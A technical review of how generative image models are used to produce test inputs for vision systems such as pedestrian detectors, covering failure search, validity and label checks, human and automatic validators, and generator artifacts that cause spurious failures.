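A counterfactual explanation is the smallest meaningful change to an image that changes a model's answer. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, produce such changes by guiding a diffusion model with the classifier's own gradients. Their program, DiME, adds noise to a photo and removes it again, as SDEdit does. At each denoising step it estimates what the finished image would look like, runs the classifier on that estimate and shifts the next step to lower

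$$\lambda_c L_{class}+\lambda_p L_{perc}$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards the chosen answer, and the second keeps the image close to the photo. DiME avoids computing a gradient through the whole denoising chain by rescaling the gradient from the clean estimate. It is still slow. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) reports around 1,800 denoising steps per image.

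If the classifier's answer doesn't change, DiME raises λ_c from 8 to 10 and then to 15. The images that the classifier handles most reliably therefore get the strongest push toward a different answer, and probably the most distortion.

DiME also can't serve as a test generator unless it is required to change the model's answer without changing the correct answer. One of its tasks was to change a classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". If it does so by adding a smile to the face, the classifier is right both times.

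Oueslati and colleagues describe a second danger, which is that a counterfactual search can turn into an ordinary adversarial attack, because invisible noise can also change the answer while keeping the image close to the original. HyNeA's loss likewise rewards changing the answer and staying close to the original. Its edits were clearly visible, with an average LPIPS of 0.31 on street scenes, but invisible noise could still have contributed to the changed answers.

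According to *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural photos, while the gradient pulls it towards the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. A natural-looking image with an almost invisible disturbance meets both goals. Cropping or rotating an image usually spoils such a disturbance, so Collins and colleagues average the classifier's output over several transformed copies before calculating the gradient.

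This remedy wasn't enough, possibly because the gradient then pushed some images away from natural photos altogether. The researchers also steered the diffusion model towards images that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. These images fooled other classifiers more often and had more in common with real misclassified photos. But an image with features of two classes may have no clear correct label, so a tester would have to check the labels carefully.

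### Learning the distribution of failures

Diffusion models have a second use in testing that doesn't involve photographs. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train one to generate disturbances, such as errors in sensor readings, and a conventional simulator then runs the system with them. Their method, DiFS, tries to sample from the distribution of all failures:

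$$p^*(x)\propto \mathbb 1\big[\rho(x)\le r_{fail}\big]\,p(x)$$

Here x is a sequence of disturbances, p(x) is its normal probability, and the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Failures are too rare to train on directly, so DiFS approaches them in stages:

1. The program draws ordinary disturbances, simulates them and records the safety margins.
2. It trains the diffusion model to generate disturbances that lead to a requested margin.
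3. It requests margins between the current threshold and failure, and simulates the results.
4. It lowers the threshold to a level that 30% to 50% of the new results reach, retrains the model on the low-margin results and returns to step 3.

Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a bell-shaped distribution, or a mixture of two, to the worst results. Coverage in the table is the share of known failures with at least one generated sample nearby.

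| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing, 400 dimensions | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Moon landing, 400 dimensions | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Moon landing, 400 dimensions | Cross-entropy | 0% | – |
| F-16 avoiding the ground, 1,200 dimensions | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground, 1,200 dimensions | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
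| F-16 avoiding the ground, 1,200 dimensions | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

On the moon landing task, adaptive stress testing produced the most failures, but they were nearly all alike. Failure rate is therefore a poor measure of a search if the tester wants to know the different ways a system can fail.

The 1,200 dimensions are six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, not pixels. DiFS used 100,000 simulations for this problem. If each simulation required 200 camera frames, and each frame took one second to generate, the images alone would take about 230 days on one graphics card.

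*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a crossroads where the starting positions of two cars vary. The diffusion model generates errors in the tested car's measurements of the other car's position and speed.

| Other car comes from | Failures with ordinary noise | Failures with the diffusion model | Failures with cross-entropy |
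|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.34% | 0% |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.69% |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 1.38% |

The 21.34% rate applies to only one of the four directions. In the other three, the diffusion model did about as well as the simpler method or worse. It did achieve higher coverage in all of them.

Neither study tests how a detector interprets an image. A tester could in principle use DiFS to search a generator's parameters, but DiFS would learn a distribution that includes spurious failures along with real ones.

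### Why the search drifts towards bad images

A search produces flawed images more often than random sampling from the same generator does, because any image the detector gets wrong scores well, even if the image is flawed.

Suppose the detector has a true margin of 0.20 in every condition, so it never really fails. Rendering flaws shift the measured margin at random, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A random image then has a 2.3% chance of showing a false failure. The lowest measured margin averages about 0.05 among ten images and about −0.12 among 1,000. A search that tries 1,000 images and reports the worst one will almost certainly report a false failure.

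Real generators' flaws tend to cluster, which makes the drift worse. A generator that draws one setting badly probably draws similar settings badly too, and an adaptive search that finds one spurious failure goes on to explore the settings around it. For example, Le Coz and colleagues found that nearly all their images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, but the effect vanished when they replaced rain with snow. If the classifier handles cartoons poorly, a search would favor this description because of the cartoon style rather than the rain.

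The street scenes from GIFTbench show the same tendency. According to Weissl and colleagues, GIFTbench mainly degraded the images until they were too unlike ordinary photos for the detector to work reliably. Gradients add another risk because they can lead the search to precise pixel patterns that random changes would almost never produce.

### What constraints cost

One way to limit the drift is to keep the search close to images that the generator draws well. In a GAN, these tend to lie near the average latent vector w̄, and truncation pulls every vector towards it:

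$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w)$$

A ψ of 1 leaves the images unchanged, and lower values make them more typical. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measured how ψ affects Mimicry's tests. Two people judged 25 failures at each setting. Diversity is the average LPIPS between the valid images.

| Dataset | ψ | Judged valid | Valid failures per 100 starting vectors | Diversity |
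|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0 | 44% | 2.2 | 0.194 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.6 | 80% | 4.4 | 0.152 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.5 | 68% | 3.8 | 0.143 |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 1.0 | 52% | 4.7 | 0.424 |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.6 | 68% | 10.7 | 0.383 |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 0.5 | 64% | 13.5 | 0.338 |

The constraint reduced variety, but the number of valid failures per starting vector roughly doubled at ψ = 0.6. The loss of variety could matter more in road scenes, where pulling images towards the average also makes unusual clothing and vehicles less likely to appear. The images tested were tiny and showed single objects, so the best setting for a street scene may be quite different.

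*EMPERROR* (2024) sets a hard limit on how many standard deviations each latent vector can move from the mean, instead of pulling every vector inwards. It generates errors in a detector's output rather than images, but a tester could apply the same limit to an image generator.

Smaller steps also help preserve image quality, but they slow the search. With very low learning rates, HyNeA took up to 20 minutes per ImageNet test. Higher rates brought this below about 200 seconds but visibly damaged the images.

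Another constraint protects the object that the detector has to find. *AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) leaves a vehicle's pixels unchanged and uses the detector's gradients to guide an inpainting model that redraws the rest of the image. The vehicle can't vanish or lose its wheels, so its label remains correct unless the new surroundings make the scene absurd. Some of the generated images contained uneven road markings or unnatural text.

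Only 6.58% of the images caused a detection failure, which matches 5 of the 76 car images in the study's similarity analysis. HyNeA, which can redraw the whole scene, reached 100%. The two studies used different detectors and generators, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the vehicle unchanged. But a search that can't change the part of the image showing the vehicle can't find failures caused by the vehicle's colour or by rain in front of it.

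*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) searches a tree of named features instead of a latent space. One of its requirements is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is less than 10 m ahead in the same lane. The program starts with a real photo on which the driving model obeys this rule, and a diffusion model replaces the vehicle in front. A second model that answers questions about images then compares the failures with the passes to find which features the failures share. In the next round, the program changes only the vehicle's colour or only its type.

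This led to failures with trucks and with blue, green and teal vehicles, although teal wasn't in the original tree. An engineer can understand these results immediately, but a flaw in how the diffusion model renders teal cars would produce the same finding. To save time, the program can also drop features that cause no errors when changed alone, so it may never identify a failure that requires both an unusual colour and an unusual type of vehicle.

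## Is the generated image still a fair test with a known right answer?

A search counts an image as a failure whenever the detector's output differs from the expected label. This is fair only if the image belongs to the domain the detector has to work in and the label is still right. A realistic image can violate either condition.

| Generated image | Realistic | Valid | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
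| A convincing street from which the generator has removed the labelled pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No |
| A street with crude white lines for rain and a plainly visible pedestrian | No | Yes | Yes |
| A convincing pedestrian on a flooded road, for a car whose maker excludes floods | Yes | No | Yes |

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the labels in use. An image for a road test must meet this condition and also fall within the driving system's operational design domain. A snowstorm may fall within the operational design domain, but if the snow hides everything, nobody can say where the pedestrian is.

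### What people saw in the test images

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools that change an image until a classifier gets it wrong:

- DeepXplore brightens or darkens the image, or covers parts of it with patches.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- Sinvad changes single numbers in a generator's latent vector.
- Feature Perturbations changes values in the first layers of a GAN, within the range seen in training.
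- DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves its control points.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of a handwritten five and 100 of a five from a house number. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 of a pizza. The researchers divided the images among 110 surveys and recruited 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing platform, two per survey. The assessors said what each image showed, or that it showed nothing from the domain.

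In the table, the first number is the percentage of images that people found valid, leaving out those on which the two assessors disagreed. The second is the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
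| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Most of the images Sinvad generated looked like house numbers, but only 9% of the valid images still showed a five. In the other 91%, the classifier may have been right when the tool recorded an error.

The 50% for DLFuzz is odd, because faint noise shouldn't turn a five into another digit. The house numbers are only 32 pixels wide and often include parts of neighbouring digits, and the assessors disagreed on about a quarter of them. Some assessors probably misread images that were already hard to read, so these results may overstate the tools' errors. Having the same assessors label the unmodified photos would show by how much.

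### DAIV and SelfOracle

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier. In simplified form, they reject an image x if its restored version x̂ differs too much from it:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2>\tau$$

SelfOracle fits a statistical distribution to the errors on training images and sets the threshold τ so that only 0.01% of such errors would exceed it. DAIV also needs images from another domain, such as pictures of clothes when the task is to read digits, and chooses the threshold that best separates the two sets.

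The validators' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people found 819 of the 914 undisputed images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have been right 90% of the time. Adding up the study's counts gives the following totals.

| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Valid images wrongly rejected, out of 819 | 216 | 107 |
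| Invalid images correctly rejected, out of 95 | 40 | 29 |

All of SelfOracle's correct rejections, and 30 of DAIV's 40, were house numbers from DeepJanus. These images are black and white, unlike the training photos, and the validators rejected nearly all of them whether or not people could read them. SelfOracle accepted one of the 76 images, and people had judged that one invalid.

On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones. The original digits have a black background, so a little grey makes a digit unlike the originals even when it is still readable. DeepXplore also turned some images almost entirely white or black, which an autoencoder can probably reconstruct with little error.

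Both validators accepted every pizza image, including patchworks of texture in which people did not recognise any object. An autoencoder trained on very varied photos learns to restore almost any texture. The same could happen with road photos.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same evolutionary search with three kinds of generator: VAEs, GANs and Stable Diffusion, which they trained further for each task. They started with 100 images per task and dropped those the classifier already got wrong. They then ran the search for up to 250 rounds to try to cause an error. A total of 364 people judged the results, with two people judging each image.

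The table shows the results for the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of misclassified images, the number of these that both people found valid, and the number that also kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
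| Teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

The diffusion model needed the fewest rounds on the first three tasks, averaging 13 to 27 per failure against 26 to 107 for the GANs. On teddy bears and pizzas, the VAE needed one to three rounds, but few of its starting images were good enough for the classifier to recognise.

On house numbers, the diffusion model caused the most misclassifications but produced the fewest usable tests. On the more complex photos, it still led when only usable tests were counted. Street scenes resemble those photos more than they resemble digits, which favours diffusion models for road tests, although they took one to two seconds per image, compared with at most 21 milliseconds for the GANs.

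Maryam and colleagues found no clear sign that larger steps harm validity or labels, except for the diffusion model on house numbers. There, the larger step raised misclassifications from 66 to 95 but cut the number with a valid image and the right label from 15 to 4.

### Checks on street scenes and industrial photos

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method much like LANCE, except that ControlNet redraws the photo from its edges. Five crowd workers judged each image, and a verdict counted only if at least four agreed. Of 300 random images based on ImageNet, 299 kept their label. In a sample of 100 images that the classifier ResNet-18 had misclassified, only 82.7% of those with a clear verdict were valid.

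The second figure matters more to a tester, who acts on failures, but it is hard to reconcile with the first. ResNet-18 misclassified 53% of all the generated images. If 17% of the misclassified images were invalid, then at least 9% of all the images were invalid, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images rather than one. The two samples used different types of question, which may explain part of the gap.

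The team also generated 10,000 images from scenes in SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, and asked the workers about a random sample of 100. Among images with a clear verdict, the road was preserved in 98.9% and the vehicles in all 24. Only 15 of the 100 images contained pedestrians. The workers agreed on 13 of these and found the pedestrians preserved in 11. A segmentation model's accuracy on pedestrians fell by 34 percentage points on the redrawn scenes. If about 15% of the pedestrians had disappeared, wrong labels could explain up to 15 of those points, though 13 scenes are far too few for a reliable estimate.

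Some labels need an expert to check them. In Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, InstructPix2Pix added rain, fog or snow to photos of power lines. Two trained labellers could spot distorted images but couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked, so specialists checked the images that the labellers had passed. Only 54.2% of the images were valid.

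Ghobari and colleagues then compared 13 automatic scores with these verdicts. The VAE's reconstruction error had almost no correlation with validity (0.02). The best score, which compared neural-network features before and after the edit, had a correlation of 0.78. But on small photos with simpler changes, such as frost and contrast, the same score's correlation was only 0.01. A check that works on one dataset therefore may not work on another.

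Their own tool combines all 13 scores and sends uncertain cases to a person. On the power-line images, it was 96% accurate when people labelled 19.5% of them. The 96% includes the human labels, all counted as correct, so about 5% of the automatic decisions were wrong.

### How other automatic checks go wrong

#### Distance to real photos

A validator can measure how far an edited image lies from real photos of the same weather. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, start from

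$$d_k(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^T\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(x-\mu_k)}$$

where x is a list of the image's neural-network features, and μ_k and Σ_k are the mean and covariance of those features in real photos of condition k. They subtract the distance to photos of all the adverse conditions together, so that features common to every road matter less.

Ruck and colleagues tested six editing tools on 40 clear-day road photos. Measured by the distance between image features, every tool's night images were 65 to 110 times further from real night photos than other real night photos were. Yet three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, gave the two best tools a 95.8% acceptance rate at night. Ruck and colleagues suspect that the features mostly reflect overall brightness and colour, which is plausible, but they had no human judgements to confirm it.

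#### Segmentation overlap and a second detector

One check uses a segmentation network to compare the outline of a road or vehicle before and after an edit, as the road-overlap validator did in the Udacity tests. This check misses changes inside the outline, such as a traffic light that turns from red to green. It also rejects a good image if the network can't find the road in fog.

A second detector can check whether the pedestrian is still there, but it makes mistakes too. For *How Well Do Vision–Language Models Understand Cities?* (2025), people checked automatic labels for street photos. They accepted 95% of those based on segmentation but only 88% of those from object detection, mainly because the detector counted objects that people couldn't see. Such a detector could report a pedestrian whom the generator has removed.

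#### A vision-language model as judge

Ruck and colleagues asked their three models whether the weather looked real and whether the rest of the scene was unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 76% of the edited images, GPT-4o 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44%. Whether an image passes can therefore depend on which model judges it.

Gemini also accepted 99% of real photos, more than the other two models did, so Ruck and colleagues suggest that it is more sensitive to flaws in edited images. But the models judged only the weather in real photos, which is an easier test to pass. Even so, the three models rejected real rain photos in 7% of their combined verdicts and real snow photos in 8%.

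The reasons for rejection differed between tools. For the filter library imgaug, 97.5% of rejections were based only on unrealistic appearance. For the image editors GPT-Image-1 and Qwen, 74% and 67% of rejections were based only on changes to the scene. As generators improve, wrong labels may therefore become a bigger problem than poor realism.

A judge may also overlook small shifts in position. The three models accepted 86% of GPT-Image-1's edits, but Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, found that the same editor tends to redraw a scene instead of changing it in place, so objects no longer line up with the original. They tested tasks such as turning a photo into a segmentation mask, and weather edits may shift objects less. For the 40-pixel-wide pedestrian in the opening example, a shift of 15 pixels is enough to turn a correct detection into a miss.

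The three judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports lower agreement on synthetic street scenes than on photographs across the models it tested, so a judge that does well on photographs may be less reliable on generated images.

### Rare images and shared blind spots

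A validator that accepts only familiar images can reject the situations the search is meant to find, which are those the training data hardly covers. Suppose one training photo in 20,000 shows a person in a reflective coat at night. The autoencoder has had little chance to learn such a scene, so a good generated version may well exceed SelfOracle's threshold. DeepRoad's validator, which also measures distance to training images, rejected every real photo of rain.

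Scores that compare an image with its source have a similar bias. Heavy fog changes a photo more than light fog does, so a limit on the change removes images with heavy fog first, even if people can still see the pedestrian. In both cases the remaining tests are easier, so the detector looks better than it is.

A validating network can also share the weaknesses of the system under test, particularly if both were trained on the same photos. In a made-up example, a generator preserves the pedestrian in 900 images, and the system misses the pedestrian in 90 of them. The validator also fails to detect the pedestrian in 90 images and wrongly rejects them as having lost the pedestrian.

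| | Errors are independent | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Images that both networks get wrong | 9 | 54 |
| Images left in the test | 810 | 810 |
| System's misses left in the test | 81 | 36 |
| Measured miss rate | 10% | 4.4% |

The true miss rate is 10%. If the validator's errors overlap with the system's, the measured rate is less than half of that, and the final result doesn't show the discrepancy. Training the validator on different data reduces the overlap. A tester can also have people check every image that the system got wrong and the validator rejected, since these include the hidden weaknesses.

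### Labels that are only partly right

A classifier's test image has one label, but a street scene may have dozens, and an edit can make some of them wrong while leaving the rest correct. If the generator adds a parked car, the car is missing from the label file, and a detector that finds it is scored as having raised a false alarm. The tester has to check the label of each existing object and look for new objects.

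Occlusion makes even a single box ambiguous. Suppose the labelled pedestrian is 100 pixels tall and the generator adds a snowbank that hides the lower 60. If the detector draws a perfect box around the visible part, its IoU with the original label is 0.4, so the tester records a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the snowbank hides only 40 pixels, the IoU is 0.6 and the same behaviour counts as correct. The tester should decide beforehand whether boxes cover the whole body or only the visible part, and in the second case update the labelled boxes after the edit.

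Fog raises a different problem, since the pedestrian is still there but gradually becomes impossible to see. At some density it is no longer fair to count a miss as the detector's error. One solution is to set a minimum visibility and exclude fainter objects from the score, whether or not the detector finds them. The car must still cope with those scenes, for instance by slowing down, but testing that requires the whole vehicle.

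### When people disagree

Assessors are most likely to disagree about borderline images, and a search tends to produce many of those. Riccio and Tonella left disputed images out of their percentages, which can make a result look more certain than it is. They report that 60% of Sinvad's pizza images were valid, but that figure covers only the 10 of 20 images on which the assessors agreed. With the other ten included, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Maryam and colleagues counted disputed images against the generator, which gives the lower end of the range. It would be better to report both ends.

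A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

p_o is the share of images on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Ghobari and colleagues' labellers reached a kappa of 0.69, and they still had to discard about 13% of the images. Kappa can understate agreement. GPT-4o and Gemini had a kappa of only 0.13 on real weather photos, even though they agreed on more than 92% of them. Both models accepted over 90% of the photos, so they would have agreed on 91% by chance.

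The survey's time limit also matters. For the small photos used by Ghobari and colleagues, people had at most 200 milliseconds to label each image, and the original label still held in 80.7% of cases. With more time, they might have recognised more of the images. A driver at 50 km/h covers 14 m in one second, so a short limit is reasonable for some road tests, but the tester should state it.

It also matters who judges and which images they see. *RBT4DNN* (2025) generates driving images from written safety requirements. Its co-authors judged samples independently and examined failing tests to estimate how many were false alarms. Checking the failures separately is good practice, as the gap in DILLEMA's results shows. But co-authors know what an image is supposed to show, and may see a faint pedestrian because they expect one. Outside assessors who see neither the prompt nor the detector's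 answer are better. If they still disagree about whether a pedestrian is visible, the tester can label the image ambiguous and report the detector's results on ambiguous images separately.

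## When a detector fails on a generated image, is the generator to blame?

A generated image can pass every validity check and still contain a flaw that makes the detector fail. Some flaws are too faint for people to see, and others are easy to overlook in a busy street scene. Even a small share of flawed images can cause a large share of the failures that a search finds.

### How many reported failures are spurious?

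In the driving-simulator study by Baresi and colleagues, about 6% of the images that passed the validator showed a different road. Suppose that 6% of a tester's accepted images are faulty, and that the detector fails on 80% of the faulty images and 5% of the sound ones. These two failure rates are illustrative, not measured. For 1,000 accepted images, they give:

| | Images | Failures |
|---|---|---|
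| Faulty | 60 | 48 |
| Sound | 940 | 47 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 |

About half of the reported failures come from faulty images. Around three of those 48 would probably have happened without the fault, since the detector also fails on 5% of sound images. In general, if q is the share of faulty images, a the failure rate on them and b the failure rate on sound ones, the share of failures from faulty images is

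$$S=\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

Faulty images account for a larger share of the reported failures when the detector is better. If it fails on only 1% of sound images, the share is 84%. The 6% is uncertain because it comes from only 51 images. The true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 16%, which would put the share between roughly 15% and 75%. A search probably raises the share further by moving towards settings that the generator draws badly.

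### Patterns too faint to see

Most image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in several steps. A common way to double the size is to spread each number over neighbouring pixels. If each number covers three pixels with equal weight and the next one starts two pixels further along, their contributions overlap at every second pixel. A row of ones then becomes 2, 1, 2, 1 instead of a uniform row. Training adjusts the weights to correct most of this, but a faint, regular pattern can remain across the image.

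Forensic programs recognise generated images by traces that the generator leaves. *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains* (2025) describes programs that look for irregularities in an image's frequencies, and others that test how well a diffusion model can reconstruct the image. Most current generators use an autoencoder to produce the final pixels, and *Déjà VAE* (2026) explains that an autoencoder changes its own output very little when it processes that output again. This trace is fragile, however, and none of the autoencoders in the study recovered it on images collected from the web.

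A network can behave very differently on real and generated images. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used four generators to make 32,200 counterparts to real ImageNet photos. They then deliberately constructed a worst-case classifier that was wrong on at most 0.5% of the generated images and on 99.25% of the real ones. Ordinary networks behaved far better.

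There is less evidence that faint patterns affect ordinary object detectors. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews a method called PASTA, whose developers found that fine detail varies less in synthetic images than in real ones. PASTA randomly varies the strength of each frequency during training, and this made detectors trained on synthetic images work significantly better on real photos. Detectors therefore seem to pick up such statistics, although "synthetic" here includes computer graphics as well as generated images.

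#### Information hidden by CycleGAN

CycleGAN's cycle loss encourages it to add faint patterns, because the loss penalises any detail that is missing after an image is translated and then translated back. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it to turn aerial photos into street maps and back. In one example, a roof with black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet the dots reappeared in the restored photo because the first generator had encoded them in tiny variations of the grey.

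Adding noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map was enough to disrupt the restored photo almost completely, and so was saving the map as a JPEG. The hidden signal was also spread out. When Chu and colleagues added a tree to the photo, the map changed far beyond the tree.

CycleGAN's second generator responded to this signal because it had learned to decode it during training. A pedestrian detector has had no such training and may not respond to it. A quick test is to save the generated image as a JPEG and run the detector again. If the failure disappears, and the same compression hardly affects the detector on real photos, a faint pattern in the generated image is a likely cause.

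### Small objects and latent compression

Latent diffusion models lose detail when they compress an image. The recent autoencoders compared in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) store each block of 8 by 8 pixels as 16 numbers, so 48 numbers replace the 576 colour values of a distant pedestrian who fills three blocks. Older versions of Stable Diffusion use only four numbers per block, or 12 for the same pedestrian. The decoder fills in the missing detail with whatever usually appears in such places.

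Autoencoders visibly degrade faces and lettering. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) reports that small faces copied by the autoencoder of FLUX.1, a widely used image model, had a similarity of only 0.53 to the originals. A new design raised this to 0.65 and improved the accuracy of small text by about 17 percentage points. When *Pixel-Perfect Depth with Semantics-Prompted Diffusion Transformers* (2025) passed correct depth maps through two Stable Diffusion autoencoders, stray points appeared at the edges of objects, even with the newer 16-number version.

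*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers on autoencoder copies of ImageNet photos and tested them on real photos. Overall accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%, but accuracy on fine detail fell from 51.6% to about 37.5%. The copies had lost information that classifiers can use. The experiment changed the training images rather than the test images, so it doesn't show how often an existing detector would miss a distant pedestrian in a copy.

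### Blended, missing and invented objects

A GAN learns which objects are common in the target photos as well as what the weather looks like. If the rainy photos contain few pedestrians, the generator can make its output more typical by removing some pedestrians.

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained CycleGAN to convert one type of brain scan into another. Half of the source scans showed tumours, and the researchers varied the share in the target collection from 0% to 100%. The generator removed tumours from scans of sick patients when none of the target scans showed tumours, and added them to scans of healthy brains when all of the target scans did.

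A separate classifier labelled more images as showing tumours as the share of tumours in the target collection rose. It was only 80% accurate on ordinary scans, but its errors can't explain this trend. A generator trained on matching pairs with a simple pixel loss showed the least bias.

Generated road images have similar problems. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) lists colours that bleed into neighbouring areas, blended features, missing objects and invented ones. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes faulty vehicle images that the researchers found by inspection and removed. In some, the generator had added extra vehicles or filled in the hidden parts of a vehicle with invented detail. In others, it had changed a vehicle's outline or merged the vehicle with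 another object.

Lambertenghi and Stocco also measured how image translation affects the detector YOLOv3. They had about 1,000 real road photos with matching simulator images, and used pix2pix and CycleGAN to make the simulator images look real, saving each generator early, midway and late in training. YOLOv3's errors on the translated images were statistically indistinguishable from its errors on the real photos only with the late CycleGAN. Its confidence still differed significantly, so similar errors don't mean that the detector responds to translated and real images in the same way.

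The study also tested OC-TSS, the segmentation check that Baresi and colleagues later used on roads. For vehicles in pix2pix images, its score correlated with YOLOv3's prediction error at 0.49 to 0.57. In images from the late CycleGAN, the correlation was only 0.15. A check that catches the gross faults of a weak generator may therefore be a poor predictor of the failures that remain with a better one.

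### Distorted pedestrians

A generator can put a pedestrian in the right place and still get the body wrong. A box or a depth map gives the person's position and outline, but many poses fit the same outline. In *BodyBridge*, Azer and Flohr (2026) measured these errors in video that a diffusion model generated from CARLA simulations. The simulator records the true position of every joint, so they could check each generated body against it.

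A test of 600 clips, with 16,217 views of pedestrians and cyclists, checked for bodies with left and right reversed, single pairs of limbs swapped, limbs merged into one, and limbs shortened to stumps. When only a depth map guided the generator, 66.6% of joints within 15 m of the camera were within half a torso diagonal of their correct positions. BodyBridge, which also gives the generator the body part shown at each pixel, raised this to 81.2%.

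Facing direction was worse. On a matched set of people close to the camera, the depth-guided model got it wrong in 53% of the frames that could be scored, compared with 16% for BodyBridge. The 53% is about what guessing would give, which makes sense because a person's outline looks much the same from the front and the back.

These errors come from a pose-estimation network that also makes mistakes on the original simulator images, so Azer and Flohr ran it on those images too, to separate its mistakes from the generator's. The network failed to recover 9.4% of nearby people with depth guidance and 5.7% with BodyBridge, so the way a generator draws the body affects whether a network finds the person. Beyond 30 m, depth guidance did better, and the network recovered 23% of people with it and 17% with BodyBridge.

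The study's evidence on ordinary pedestrian detection is indirect. Azer and Flohr added about 900 generated frames to a detector's training data and tested it on real photos. Across nine versions of the frames, detection tended to be better when the generated bodies were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.81), though other differences in appearance between the versions may have contributed. A reversed body probably matters less for a detector that only draws a box around a person than for a system that predicts whether the person will step into the road.

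### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a search reports the pedestrian from the opening example. The detector's confidence was 0.90 on the original photo and 0.42 on the generated image with dusk, moderate rain and a dark coat. The tester wants to know whether the conditions or the generator caused the drop.

General image scores aren't enough to tell whether the generator is to blame. Zarei and colleagues found no significant difference in similarity scores between images that caused failures and images that didn't, and took this as a sign that the images that caused failures weren't highly unrealistic. But only about five of the 76 images had caused failures, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference. The tester learns more from the six checks below, which start with the easiest.

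#### Pass the photo through with no edit

The tester sends the original photo through the generator without asking for a change, then runs the detector on the copy. With a latent diffusion model, the tester encodes and decodes the photo, then repeats the full process with the original caption. With a weather GAN like DeepRoad's, the tester uses the sunny encoder and the sunny generator. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60 on the copy, processing alone can account for 0.30 of the total drop of 0.48. If it falls only to 0.88, routine processing is an unlikely cause.

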